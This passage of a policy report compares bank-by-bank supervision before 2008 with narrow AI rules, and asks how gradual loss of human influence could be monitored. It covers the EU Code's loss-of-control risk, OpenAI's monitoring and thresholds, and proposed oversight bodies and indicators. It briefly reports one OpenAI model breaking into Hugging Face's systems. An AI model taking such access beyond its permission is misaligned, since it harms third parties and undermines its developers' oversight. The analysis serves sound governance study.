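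Bank-by-bank supervision could miss both the dangers that banks share and the effects of one bank's failure on others. Borio thought that cases in which many banks were exposed to the same danger, such as falling property prices, mattered much more than those in which one failure caused the next, although many people pictured banking crises the second way. He saw shared exposure in Japan and the Nordic countries around 1990. Brunnermeier and colleagues gave more weight to failures spreading from bank to bank. They suggested that if the British government had let Northern Rock fail, two similar banks might have faced runs the next day. When a car company fails, by contrast, its rivals usually gain customers.

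The other three losses appeared in banking too. Banks moved risks into structured investment vehicles, legally separate companies whose assets did not appear in the banks' own accounts. This improved the supervisors' figures without reducing the risk.

The measures were also a poor guide to safety. Borio noticed that signs of risk tend to fall during a boom and are sometimes lowest near its peak, because rising prices make loans look safer. The capital rules also depended little on how a bank borrowed, so a bank could meet them while relying on loans it had to renew every few weeks. Brunnermeier and colleagues thought Northern Rock might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer terms.

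Finally, responsibility for the system as a whole was weak. Preventing systemic risk, meaning danger to the whole financial system, was an official aim of many supervisors, but Borio found the idea vague enough to cover much less ambitious goals. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, supervisors had plenty of discretion but found it hard to use during a boom, when lenders, borrowers, politicians and the media were all enjoying the apparent success.

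Borio's warning is especially good evidence because he wrote it before the crisis. He also noted that purely bank-by-bank supervision was an extreme type. Real supervisors did look at some shared dangers, such as many banks lending to the same industry. The crisis shows that all four faults can occur together in a field full of experts and data, though a single case is not enough to tell how much damage each one did.

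Brunnermeier and colleagues still called the rules for individual banks "valid and necessary" but insufficient, and wanted system-wide supervision as well. They added that banks find it easier to get round a single rule than several that work together.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Supervisors who wanted to know how many banks owned the same bonds could, at least in principle, add up the figures from the banks' balance sheets. But nobody can add a citizen's influence over her government to her influence over her employer, because the two have no common unit.

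People also agree that a banking collapse is bad. Borio cites estimates that a crisis can easily cost a country more than a tenth of its annual output. People don't agree on the harm of gradual disempowerment, and some would call much of it progress.

Banking already had supervisors too, so after the crisis governments could give central banks a wider task and expect them to have the staff and powers to begin. No equivalent body exists for human influence, and the bodies that might share the work, such as labour ministries and election authorities, rarely deal with one another.

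Banking crises also have a long history. Brunnermeier and colleagues reckoned that the one that began in 2007 was closer to the hundredth than the first. A run on a bank is also a clear sign that something has gone wrong. AI has never taken over most of a society's work, so there are no past cases to learn from, and if it does so gradually, there may be no moment when everyone notices.

The bank crisis therefore shows only how well-run parts may together produce a dangerous whole, not how likely gradual disempowerment is. The differences between banking and AI are not reassuring, though, because supervisors missed the danger in banking even though they had balance sheets, agreement on what the harm was and a hundred earlier crises to learn from.

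### How the EU went from society as a whole to four risks

The EU's AI Act starts with a broad idea of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must be able to spread widely, and it must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

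A developer cannot test a model for harm to society as a whole, so someone had to say what the phrase means in practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, named four risks:

- helping people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- large and sophisticated cyberattacks
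- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Companies can choose whether to use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that do use it must always assess these four risks.

Developers also have to look for other risks and use their own judgement to decide which are systemic. They draw up a list and study where each risk comes from and how it might spread. The Code gives examples to consider, including economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. If a developer decides that one of these is systemic, it has to write scenarios, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as it does for cyberattacks.

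The Code therefore leaves room for developers to examine gradual disempowerment. It tells them to consider whether a harm would be hard to reverse and whether it could set off others, and gradual disempowerment fits both descriptions. It also tells them to consider how fast people are adopting AI. A conscientious developer could use these passages to justify a serious study of human influence.

But a developer could also easily leave it out. A company that worries about the concentration of power has to ask whether its own success endangers society, which is an awkward question to leave to the company. The legal definition gives it another reason to omit the risk, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. A benefits office, for example, could lose the ability to decide cases itself while using a cheap model that is several years old.

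The Code also treats loss of control narrowly, as loss of control over a model. A ministry that could no longer work without its AI system would still have control in the Code's sense, as long as it could direct the system and switch it off.

The four named risks might draw effort away from the rest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, predicted in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that risks better supported by recent evidence would get too few resources. This concern is reasonable because companies have to assess the named risks whatever else they do. However, the prediction was about a draft and does not show how developers have used the final text.

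### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for dealing with the worst dangers of its models, narrows its focus in another way. OpenAI most closely tracks dangers that meet five criteria, which it used in April 2025 to choose three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The table shows how gradual disempowerment might do on the same criteria. The answers in the last column are judgements made for this report.

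| Criterion | What it requires | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path from advanced AI to severe harm | Arguably, though critics doubt parts of the path |
| Measurable | Tests of a model that closely track its potential for harm | Mostly not, because the harm depends on how people use it |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Only in its worst forms |
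| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve on that scale with the tools of 2021 | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Not instantaneous, but perhaps irremediable |

The severity test counts deaths, injuries and dollars. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an outcome that would qualify, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs. But a comfortable population with no say over its future would not qualify, even if its situation were permanent.

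A slow harm can still meet the last criterion if nobody could repair it. The difficulty is deciding when to apply the test, because a permanent loss of influence would pass but most of the steps towards it would not. For example, a ministry that lets its last experienced caseworkers retire can still train new ones. Someone who assessed each step separately might find every one repairable until the overall loss had become permanent.

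Measurement is the biggest obstacle. OpenAI can test whether a model finds security flaws by giving it software to attack, but it cannot test in a laboratory whether a country will come to depend on the model, because other companies, voters and what the country does with its civil servants also affect that.

Even so, OpenAI may have more freedom than the criteria suggest. It tracks AI that speeds up AI research, which harms nobody directly but could bring new capabilities too fast for people to oversee. OpenAI made this risk measurable by choosing a stand-in, such as whether a model lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A developer could also look for stand-ins for dependence, although it would need data from its customers.

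### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

An earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, the category closest to human influence over culture and politics. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which it tied to a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It continued to ban people from using its products to manipulate political views, and to investigate those who tried.

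The argument about society is partly right, because one company cannot protect a country from persuasion by every other company's models. But the same is true of cyberattacks, which OpenAI still tracks. The definition of severe harm probably better explains why OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, since an election can be manipulated without killing anyone or causing measurable economic damage.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post criticising the change, instead blames the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The post accepts that this test makes some sense, since people can deal with many harms after they begin. But it argues that persuasion might be impossible to stop once it started, because the people persuaded would not want to stop it. This is a good reason to doubt that slow harms are always repairable, though the post gives no evidence that AI has persuaded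 anyone that thoroughly.

Legal requirements have since partly brought persuasion back. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the EU Code and a California law. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the Code's four risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. So a company can drop a category from its own rules and still have to deal with it because a public body lists it.

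OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and described stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and tighter security, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. In November it published safeguards for the research, internal use and release of its models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds. These measures could make the company much better at handling a dangerous model, but they would not help with a harmless-looking one that millions of offices come to depend on.

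### Which losses have people observed?

The evidence for the four losses is uneven. The table separates what people have observed from what they have only argued about AI.

| Loss | What people have observed | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Links go unobserved | Banks shared the same exposures; Robodebt misused annual tax figures | Losses in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another |
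| Harm moves | Banks moved risks out of their accounts | Employers will replace staff to avoid rules that protect staff |
| The measure replaces the goal | Banks met capital rules while relying on fragile borrowing | Offices will report perfect review rates while losing control |
| Nobody is responsible for the remainder | Bank supervisors had a vague duty to protect the whole system | Gaps between AI rules will let human influence decline |

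Robodebt is the only entry in the middle column that involves automated decisions, and its software did simple arithmetic. The other observations come from banking. Conklin's school example is invented, so it does not count as an observation.

Anyone can see the gaps in the AI rules by reading what the EU Code and OpenAI's criteria leave to others. The harm from those gaps is still a prediction. Narrow AI rules have not been shown to have reduced human influence, and the two-part model does not prove that they will, because its numbers are invented.

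### The case for narrow rules

People who write narrow rules can defend them well because someone can test and enforce them. The best recent example is Astra, an OpenAI model that turned out to be very good at hacking.

In August 2026 OpenAI saw early signs that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused some of its work on the model, paused one type of training for two weeks, and introduced new monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this monitoring added about 20 percent to the company's use of computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI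 therefore had to add stronger safeguards.

A duty to prevent every harm to society may in practice bind nobody. If the threshold had barred OpenAI from releasing a model that reduces human influence over society, some of its staff would have said that Astra crossed the line, and others that it gave people more influence by helping them do more. No test could have settled the disagreement, and the release would probably have gone ahead on schedule.

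Banking also supports this defence. The failure of narrow rules in 2008 is a poor argument for vague ones, because the supervisors who were supposed to protect the whole system had a broad aim and plenty of discretion, but did too little. Brunnermeier and colleagues concluded that system-wide supervision needed firm rules, because officials find it hard to restrain a boom on their own judgement.

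Clear categories also make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company changes its policy. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over OpenAI's new framework, but several praised its clearer risk categories. Because persuasion had been a named category, critics could notice and question its removal.

The defence has limits even where narrow rules work best. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided whether its own model had crossed it, and was rewriting the document at the time. It also had a further reason to pause, since *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the early evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which one of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. So it is hard to say how much the threshold achieved by itself.

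More importantly, the defence justifies giving a company a narrow task, but it doesn't justify assuming that somebody else will do the rest. OpenAI could reasonably say that society needed to address persuasion, and in Europe the Code partly did so. A gradual loss of human influence is also too large a problem for any one company to prevent. But no public body yet has the job of monitoring it as a whole, so if a developer leaves it to society, nobody in particular is responsible for it.

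## How can work on the parts keep the whole in view?

Governments can keep narrow rules as long as someone also watches what those rules leave out. Five safeguards could help. Financial regulators have tried some version of each since bank-by-bank supervision failed in 2008, but as safeguards for human influence, they are mostly still proposals.

| Safeguard | How it would operate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
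| Written statement of the remainder | Each body reports every year what its rules leave out and who, if anyone, is dealing with it | Officials have to admit gaps, and may do so in vague terms |
| Body responsible for the remainder | It reads the statements, looks for links between them and asks other bodies to act | Staff, and a new committee that politicians may try to steer |
| Indicators that span several parts | Ministries, companies and courts report figures that people can compare | Collecting data and arguing over what counts as influence |
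| Joint stress tests | Several bodies plan for the same emergency, then compare their plans | Months of work for everyone involved |
| Review or expiry dates | A rule lapses or comes up for debate after a few years | Good rules may lapse along with bad ones |

The written statement and the expiry date would make the promises of transparent taming binding. Churchman replied that a frank warning may not correct a false impression, which is a reason to require someone to read the statements and follow them up.

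### What can a body for the whole system do?

In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to catch dangers that fall between the country's financial regulators. The heads of those regulators sit on it, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that every voting member must sign a statement each year saying either that the government and the industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the financial system stable, or what else they should do. This is close to a written statement of the remainder, because a regulator who knows of a gap has to disclose it.

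The Council can only recommend action on most dangers. In 15 years it has made one formal recommendation to a regulator, on money market funds in 2012. The regulator acted, but its chair had reportedly asked for the recommendation because most of the other commissioners would not vote for reform. The Council's annual reports are hundreds of pages long and mostly advise regulators to keep watching a problem or continue their current policies.

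GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) repeated advice from 2016 that Congress should align the Council's powers with its mission. It also found that the Council did not regularly check its effectiveness, and in March 2026 the Council still had no process for doing so. The Council's priorities depend heavily on the Treasury Secretary, who sets the agenda. Under the last three secretaries, climate change has gone on and off its list of concerns.

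The European Systemic Risk Board, which started work in 2011, has no binding powers either, but recipients of its recommendations must act or explain why not. The Board's *Building on a decade of success* (2024) reports that recipients complied fully or largely in 77 percent of cases and gave a sufficient explanation for not acting in another 20 percent. The Board also warned 18 countries about their housing markets. All tightened their rules, but the Board later found the measures still inadequate in ten of them.

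Senior members of the Board wrote this review, so they had reason to be generous. Compliance with the Board's requests also doesn't show that the financial system became safer. And a body like this attracts extra work. EU law has given the Board about 90 tasks beyond its founding regulation, and the Board wants to drop or simplify around 30 of them, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB report on the simplification of ESRB tasks through legislative amendments* (2025).

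A body meant to protect human influence would probably need at least the European duty to act or explain, and a chair whom a new government could not easily replace. But it would be odd to protect voters' influence with a body that voters cannot redirect. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting the body demand answers while leaving decisions to elected politicians.

### Who benefits from a review date?

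The American Council can also place a large financial company that is not a bank under stricter supervision. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014, and the law required it to review each case at least once a year. By 2018 none of the four was still under the stricter supervision.

The review worked as intended for GE Capital, which had become less dangerous by selling $272 billion of its assets and cutting its short-term borrowing by 86 percent. But the insurer Prudential had more assets when the Council released it than when the Council designated it. Another insurer, MetLife, won its release in court. The Council also designated eight payment and clearing systems in 2012. The law does not require it to reconsider those, and all eight remain under the stricter rules.

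The review dates may explain only part of the difference. The rules for payment systems resembled what their regulators already did, and the systems gained access to central bank loans in return. Still, each review gives a rule's opponents a chance to remove it, and large companies are better at using such chances than benefit claimants.

It may therefore be safer to put the expiry date on the permission to automate than on the protection. A benefits office could be allowed to use its software for four years and then need a new vote to continue. Its duty to review refusals would last until the legislature repealed it. If nobody paid attention, the office would lose the software while people kept the protection. Ministers would dislike this, but they and the supplier would have a reason to present evidence.

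### Testing several bodies at once

An ordinary stress test checks whether one company could survive a crisis. In June 2023 the Bank of England launched an exercise to find out how some 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms would affect one another in a crisis. It gave them all the same hypothetical shock, in which political tensions disrupt markets for two weeks and a hedge fund collapses. The firms described what they would do, and the Bank used several rounds of answers to study how their actions would combine.

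Many of the plans did not fit together. The Bank of England (2024) reported that investment firms expected to borrow more from banks against their government bonds, but the banks intended to tighten their terms and generally would not lend more. Each plan might have looked sensible to a supervisor who read only that plan.

A similar exercise for public services might start with an AI company going offline for two weeks. Suppose the benefits agency, the tax office and the courts all use its systems. In the first round, each plans to bring back retired staff and rent a rival company's system. In the second, they learn that the rival cannot serve all three and that many of the retired staff are on two agencies' lists. The exercise would be slow, since the Bank's took 17 months from launch to final report. It would also test a sudden shock, whereas human influence may decline without one. But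 if the same agencies repeated the test every few years, they would see whether they were becoming more dependent.

The Bank of England's exercises on AI examine its danger to finance, not whether people keep their influence over institutions. The Bank is using simulations to test whether AI traders might all sell at once, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. Its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption will also include threats from advanced AI, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported.

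Finding a dependence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Britain has legal powers to regulate suppliers that its financial system cannot do without, but in April 2026 the chair of parliament's Treasury Committee complained that those powers were "sitting unused".

### Measuring influence across systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators for each system, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of popular culture that people rather than AI create, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can understand them. It also proposes tracking how power passes between systems, for example by measuring AI's role in lobbying. Measures of these links are more important for keeping the whole in view, since figures on household income, for example, would not show people's growing dependence on state support.

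A public dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators for the economy, culture and society. It shares a weakness that a forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, finds in many such proposals. Figures on AI use do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may have lost control of her work or may be getting far more done. The post suggests interviewing people as well as collecting usage figures.

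In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure that could apply to any decision-making institution. They look for decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a matter if they agree. Such a coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the matter.

In a simple example, three officials decide appeals by majority vote. Any two can settle a case, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. If an AI system replaces one official, there are still three, but two of them include the AI. If a new rule then requires the agreement of the AI and at least one official to decide an appeal either way, only two minimal coalitions remain, and both include the AI. If the remaining officials leave, the AI decides alone. In the model, the loss of human agency reaches its end point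 when a single minimal coalition decides everything.

This would let researchers compare a court with a company board, which is hard with employment figures or surveys. But the count would not change if Ana and Ben approved whatever the AI recommended. Moon and Boudreaux recognise a related danger, that AI may choose which options people see. They also recommend checking whether an organisation could return to human decisions. These are proposals, and nobody has yet used the measure to follow human influence across a real society.

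### One agency, three figures

A benefits agency could apply some of these ideas by tracking three figures. The first is the share of mistakes that its officials catch in review. The agency can measure this by planting known mistakes among the files, as suggested in the forum post, and removing them before they affect a claimant. The second is the share of the normal caseload that staff could handle without the AI supplier, which the agency could estimate from the yearly sample of cases they decide without software. The third is the share of the year's rule changes that began as a proposal from the supplier or a draft by its software, as a measure of the supplier's influence on policy.

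The results below are invented. The agency makes 100,000 decisions a year.

| Figure | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that officials catch | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Caseload that staff could handle without the supplier | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| Rule changes that began with the supplier | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the supplier's system failed for four weeks in the first year, the agency would build up a backlog of about 2,300 cases. The same failure in the fifth year would create a backlog of about 6,500. By then the supplier could also raise its price sharply, and the agency would have little choice but to pay. Someone who looked only at review accuracy would still call the arrangement a success.

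The supplier's influence also changes what review accuracy means, because officials use the agency's rules to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose the agency accepts the supplier's proposal to ignore irregular earnings and judge every claim on last month's pay. The software can easily apply this rule and officials can easily spot its errors, so review accuracy rises as the rules become better suited to the software. But a fruit picker who claims just after the harvest gets nothing, and the agency records that decision as correct.

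The right response depends on all three figures. If only the agency's ability to work without the supplier had fallen, it could train more staff. If only the supplier's influence had grown, the agency could also invite claimants to propose rules and publish whose proposals it adopted. If both had happened, the agency would need to rebuild its staff before the next contract, because an agency that cannot leave its supplier is in a weak position to reject the supplier's ideas.

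The figures have faults. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that planted mistakes test for the failures people expect, and don't reveal whether officials who notice a problem are too afraid of the legal consequences to act. If a supplier proposed sixty percent of rule changes, those changes might all be minor, or good ideas. A supplier that wanted to look less influential could send its proposals through a trade association. But even rough figures would prompt a legislator to ask why an agency with such accurate reviews could no longer manage without one company.

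### Do small gains add up?

These safeguards take time and money that a government could spend on additional narrow rules. Weick (1984) and Termeer and Dewulf (2019) argued for accumulating partial gains, or small wins. A ministry may not know where to begin if it is told to preserve human influence, but it could stop refusing claimants over misread payslips within a year. It would then have experienced staff, some grateful claimants and evidence that change is possible, which would help with the next reform.

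The Bank of England's exercise offers some support. In 2022, funds that help pension schemes match their investments to future pensions had to sell government bonds in a hurry, and the market nearly seized up. Regulators then pressed the funds to hold larger reserves. In the exercise, the government bond market coped with the shock, partly because of such reforms. But some of the pressure moved to the company bond market, where some pension schemes added to the trouble by selling bonds quickly to top up the funds' reserves. The Bank could see this because it tested the firms together.

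Small gains can also use up political attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which governments send emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the economy keeps shrinking unnoticed. Legislators who have just passed a law on automated dismissals may likewise feel they have dealt with AI in the workplace. A successful rule can also entrench a poor definition of the problem. The benefits rule, for example, might do this by keeping attention on refusals.

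*Gradual Disempowerment* describes limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight and bans on AI owning certain assets, as mostly "stopgaps", because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. A country that adopts such limits alone may also fall behind those that don't. But stopgaps may still be important steps towards something better.

Whether work on one part helps with the whole problem depends partly on whether its results can be used for other parts. If an agency meets a review rule by hiring ten experienced caseworkers, it can also use them to decide cases during an outage and to question the supplier's proposals. If it hires ten people to glance at files all day, it can still report that 100 percent of files are reviewed, but it has nobody who can do either of those jobs.
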